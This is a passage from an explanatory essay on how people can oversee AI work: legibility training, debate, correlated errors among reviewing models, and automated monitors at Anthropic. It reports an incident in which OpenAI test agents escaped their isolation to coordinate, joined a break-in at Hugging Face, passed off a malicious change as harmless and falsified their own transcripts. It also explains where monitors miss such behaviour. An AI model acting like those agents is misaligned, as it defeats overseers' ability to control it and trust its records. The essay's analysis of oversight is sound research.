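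By the end of training, people could judge the honest solutions as accurately as those from the model before training, and more of the solutions were correct. But the prover improved only about half as much as it had when the researchers rewarded only correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*. Training went badly with a much smaller verifier, and also with one as large as the prover, though the researchers can't rule out that better settings would have helped.

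Surprisingly, writing for a small model also made solutions clearer to people, which is encouraging if it holds for harder work. So far the evidence comes from one set of easy problems. The method also requires the right answers during training, so it can't be used directly on questions that nobody can answer.

Kirchner and colleagues suggested using one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite its solution. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) reports that this can improve legibility without making the system less accurate, but its experiments had not yet measured how much the rewriting helped human readers. Similarly, mathematicians got a readable version of the Riemann proof after a program had accepted an unreadable one.

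### What the judge knows afterwards

Suppose Alice's count of the primes is correct and she wins the debate. The judge has confirmed what Alice said about only one number out of a million. She believes the rest because Bob had a strong incentive to find an error and didn't. Her reason to trust the outcome is mostly about Bob, like the reasons Hardwig's B has for believing the cancer researcher. If Bob couldn't have found an error, as with an obfuscated argument, his silence is much weaker evidence. Someone who uses Freivalds's test is better off because she has to trust only her own arithmetic and the coins.

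Someone can become confident in a result without understanding it. The colour-blind woman can be almost certain that the balls differ, but she is no better at telling red from green. Similarly, a judge can correctly decide a debate about the primes without learning anything about why they become rarer.

Debates in ordinary language can give a judge some understanding. For example, a woman judging a debate about where to go on holiday learns that a passport delay would have ruined her trip and that an express service would avoid it. She can use this knowledge the next time she travels. But a good debate deals only with the point on which the answer depends, and that point may be trivial. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine two systems arguing over a large change to a program until they disagree only about which version of a library the company uses. The judge looks up the version and gives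 the right verdict. The method is efficient because she doesn't need to understand the code, but this also means she learns almost nothing about it.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines oversight as understanding a process and controlling it. By this definition, the judge has only partial oversight. She controls which system gets the reward, which may be enough to train an honest one. Kirchner and colleagues similarly argue that correctness matters more than understanding when the stakes are high. But the judge's verdict won't help her much if the program later fails for a reason neither system mentioned.

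A clear solution also shows the reader how each step leads to the next. Someone who has followed the calculation of Shawna's father's age could probably work out the ages in another family, though Kirchner and colleagues didn't ask their participants to try.

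## AI systems that read and grade other AI systems' work

Kirchner and colleagues could ask people to judge thousands of solutions because judging each one took less than a minute. When a single record is a million words or longer, people often have another AI system read it, and must then decide how much to trust that system.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI then let three outsiders examine the record, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the three investigated and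 which of their findings they trust least.

### Six days for 1,300 transcripts

The agents left more than 70,000 messages and files, and the investigators also received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. If the transcripts averaged a million words each, which is probably too low, reading them all at 86,400 words a day would take 41 years. The investigators had six days at OpenAI, over three visits.

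The investigators first had to check whether they had the right transcripts. OpenAI had initially given them about 285, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To test this set, the investigators took 100 random messages and had an AI agent look for their authors. Of the 15 messages that concerned the attack, the agent traced only three to their authors. A more thorough search by OpenAI later traced six, and a larger test suggested that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

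OpenAI then supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, which it chose by a plain text search for the location of the message board. This time the agent traced 99 of 100 random messages to an author in the set. METR concludes that the agents in these transcripts produced "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. With one miss in 100, the lower bound at the usual 95% confidence is just above 95%, though the way OpenAI chose the transcripts makes a higher share plausible.

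The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of the reading, with about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI gave them free. They ran the model over all the transcripts twelve times, each time looking for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or trying to warn them. It rated the passages it found from 1 to 5. Other copies of the model read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, and wrote reports on them. The reports came to well over a thousand pages, and the investigators didn't have time to read much of what three of the twelve searches produced.

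They read many messages themselves, along with passages the model had picked out and some random ones. But the messages were hard to interpret without their context, which was in transcripts that no person had read in full.

### Mistakes by the model that did the reading

The investigators caught some of the model's errors late. One copy overlooked a large amount of data when it drafted a chart, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. A later search found this in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, but missed it in the transcript of the agent that had started the message board. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the model's errors, but that nobody could have done a similar investigation in six days without AI.

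The model also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. One agent had tried to pass off a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as harmless, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked a second copy of the model to review the case, and it wrote that the first copy might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the other agents had approved the change.

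GPT-5.6 Sol was not a neutral reader, since about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of it. METR did not notice the model lying in its analysis but is not confident that it would have noticed. The investigators also could not rule out that some agents had falsified their transcripts more skilfully, or had altered messages before OpenAI copied them. They could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut it down. The agreed scope did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse. According to The Decoder, METR thinks an investigation covering such questions could take weeks or months.

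Some findings depend much more on the model than others do. The figure of 1,200 agents comes mostly from a text search that anyone with the files could repeat. The figure of 700 attackers depends on the model's judgement of what counted as joining in. The conclusion that the agents mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI would score their tasks depends on the model's reading of their reasoning, and people checked only parts of that reading.

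### Two reviewers who miss the same errors

If a second copy of a model checks the first, somebody still has to check the second. A third copy would need checking too, but this might not matter much if each new reviewer caught most of the errors the others had missed.

Suppose a body of work contains 1,000 errors and a reviewer misses 10% of them, or 100. If a second reviewer also misses 10%, independently of the first, it will miss 10 of those 100, so 1% of the errors remain. If the two reviewers tend to miss the same errors, and the second misses 60 of the 100, 6% remain.

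Testing the reviewers separately can't distinguish these cases. A second reviewer that misses 60 of the 100 errors the first one missed, and 40 of the 900 the first one caught, also has a miss rate of 10%. Measuring how little the second reviewer adds requires testing both on the same errors.

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Two related models from Meta did so 97% of the time. A Google model and one from another company, Writer, did so 99.87% of the time, although they have no publicly stated connection. More accurate models also tended to have more similar errors, so replacing a reviewer with a better model may make the review less independent.

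Shared errors weaken the common method of asking several models and taking the majority answer. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were unrelated, the majority would be right 99.6% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested majority voting with 15 real models. The majority was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which model was right.

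That 87% describes which wrong answer models choose once they are wrong, so it is not comparable to the 60 in 100 in the example above, which depends on how often the second reviewer fails when the first has failed. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) has some evidence on shared failures. All 37 models it tested failed on the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions. If each model had an even chance of missing a question, and their misses were unrelated, all 37 would miss a given question about once in 137 billion tries. Some questions are harder than others, and the official answers to some of the 160 may be wrong. But where the models really were wrong, a 38th model of the same kind would probably not have helped.

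Similar models may also be too generous to each other. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how far models' mistakes overlap, after allowing for chance agreement. (Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions if their mistakes are unrelated.) They found that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves.

### What CriticGPT caught and what it made up

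Measuring what a reviewer misses requires knowing where the errors are, and one way to know is to plant them. OpenAI did this in 2024 to test CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticize code. People inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and kept a record of them, so OpenAI could see whether CriticGPT found them.

CriticGPT caught more bugs than the people OpenAI paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer that didn't exist.

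False alarms can take up most of a reviewer's time if errors are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes to a program contain a bug. A model flags 45 of them, but it also flags 10% of the 950 bug-free changes, so 95 of its 140 alarms are false. A reviewer who checks the alarms can dismiss those 95, but she won't find the other five bugs unless she also reads the 860 changes the model passed.

Another drawback of planted bugs, even with better models, is that people can only plant mistakes they can think of. A reviewer that finds every planted bug may still miss kinds of error that nobody expected.

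### Anthropic's models rate Anthropic's research

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Claude "leads" a piece of work if Claude can do most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude's share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models rated the work using Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is a risk.

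A moderate error in the ratings could greatly change the result. Suppose Claude led 15% of the work, and the rating model classified all of it correctly but wrongly put an eighth of the remaining work in the same category. The index would then show about 26%. The February figure is some evidence against an error this large, because the same error would have pushed it well above 1%. But employees may have changed how they write about Claude's work since then, and a model that reads their messages could misclassify the change in wording as a change in who led the work.

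People could check the model's ratings by rating a few hundred of the same records, chosen at random, without seeing how the model rated them. Mint's account of the index does not mention such a check. People might also disagree with each other about who led a project, and the size of their disagreement would show how precise any figure could be.

METR published an outside review of Anthropic's progress in November. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR analysed about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI was a large part of the reason. This is consistent with a rise in the index but does not confirm any of the ratings, because the review addressed a different question.

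Outsiders can't fully check METR's review either, because Anthropic removed a lot of detail from it before publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check but thinks the details could help others speed up.

Anthropic also uses automated systems to monitor its agents, and about 30,000 of these agents were working at a time in August. One system checks each action before the agent takes it, and Mint reports that it blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another reads transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. Business Today says this system flags one or two transcripts in every 1,000, which implies that it reads 50 to 100 million a week and that people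 see about one in every one or two million.

Those 50 cases can show how often the most serious alarms are false, but not how often the system fails to raise an alarm when it should. To estimate that, somebody would have to read a random sample of the millions of transcripts it passed.

### Where the checking can stop

A proof checker can end the regress for claims that people can state formally. If the 15 models had written Lean proofs instead of answering questions about Colombian law, the checker could have accepted a correct proof from one model even if the other 14 had failed. People would still have to audit the formal statement and the checker. But nobody has formally specified what it means to deceive someone or lead a research project, so a proof checker could not have settled the main questions about the Hugging Face agents or Anthropic's index.

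People can also check a model's work against records of what happened. The transcripts of the Hugging Face attack did not give the time of each action, so METR used AI agents to help build a method for estimating it. OpenAI then looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates were right to within a few minutes. In a larger test on about 139,000 known times, the typical error was 12 seconds, though the worst was about nine hours. Because of these checks, the investigators did not have to trust the agents that had written the code, but they had no comparable record of why the attackers acted as they did.

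Checking against outcomes works best for tasks with a clear result, so it can give a misleading picture of other tasks. Chan and Huamani report METR's own warning that Anthropic's faster progress might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. On messier work, the outcome may take years, and people may still disagree about whether it was good.

Where there is neither a formal statement nor a clear outcome, people can read a random sample themselves. This tells them how common ordinary errors are, but as with predicted proteins, a small sample will probably miss rare ones. Reading can also be very slow, since one person would need more than three years to read 100 transcripts of a million words each. She could read short extracts instead, but METR's investigators found these hard to interpret without the surrounding context. If she asks the model for that context, her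 check is no longer independent.
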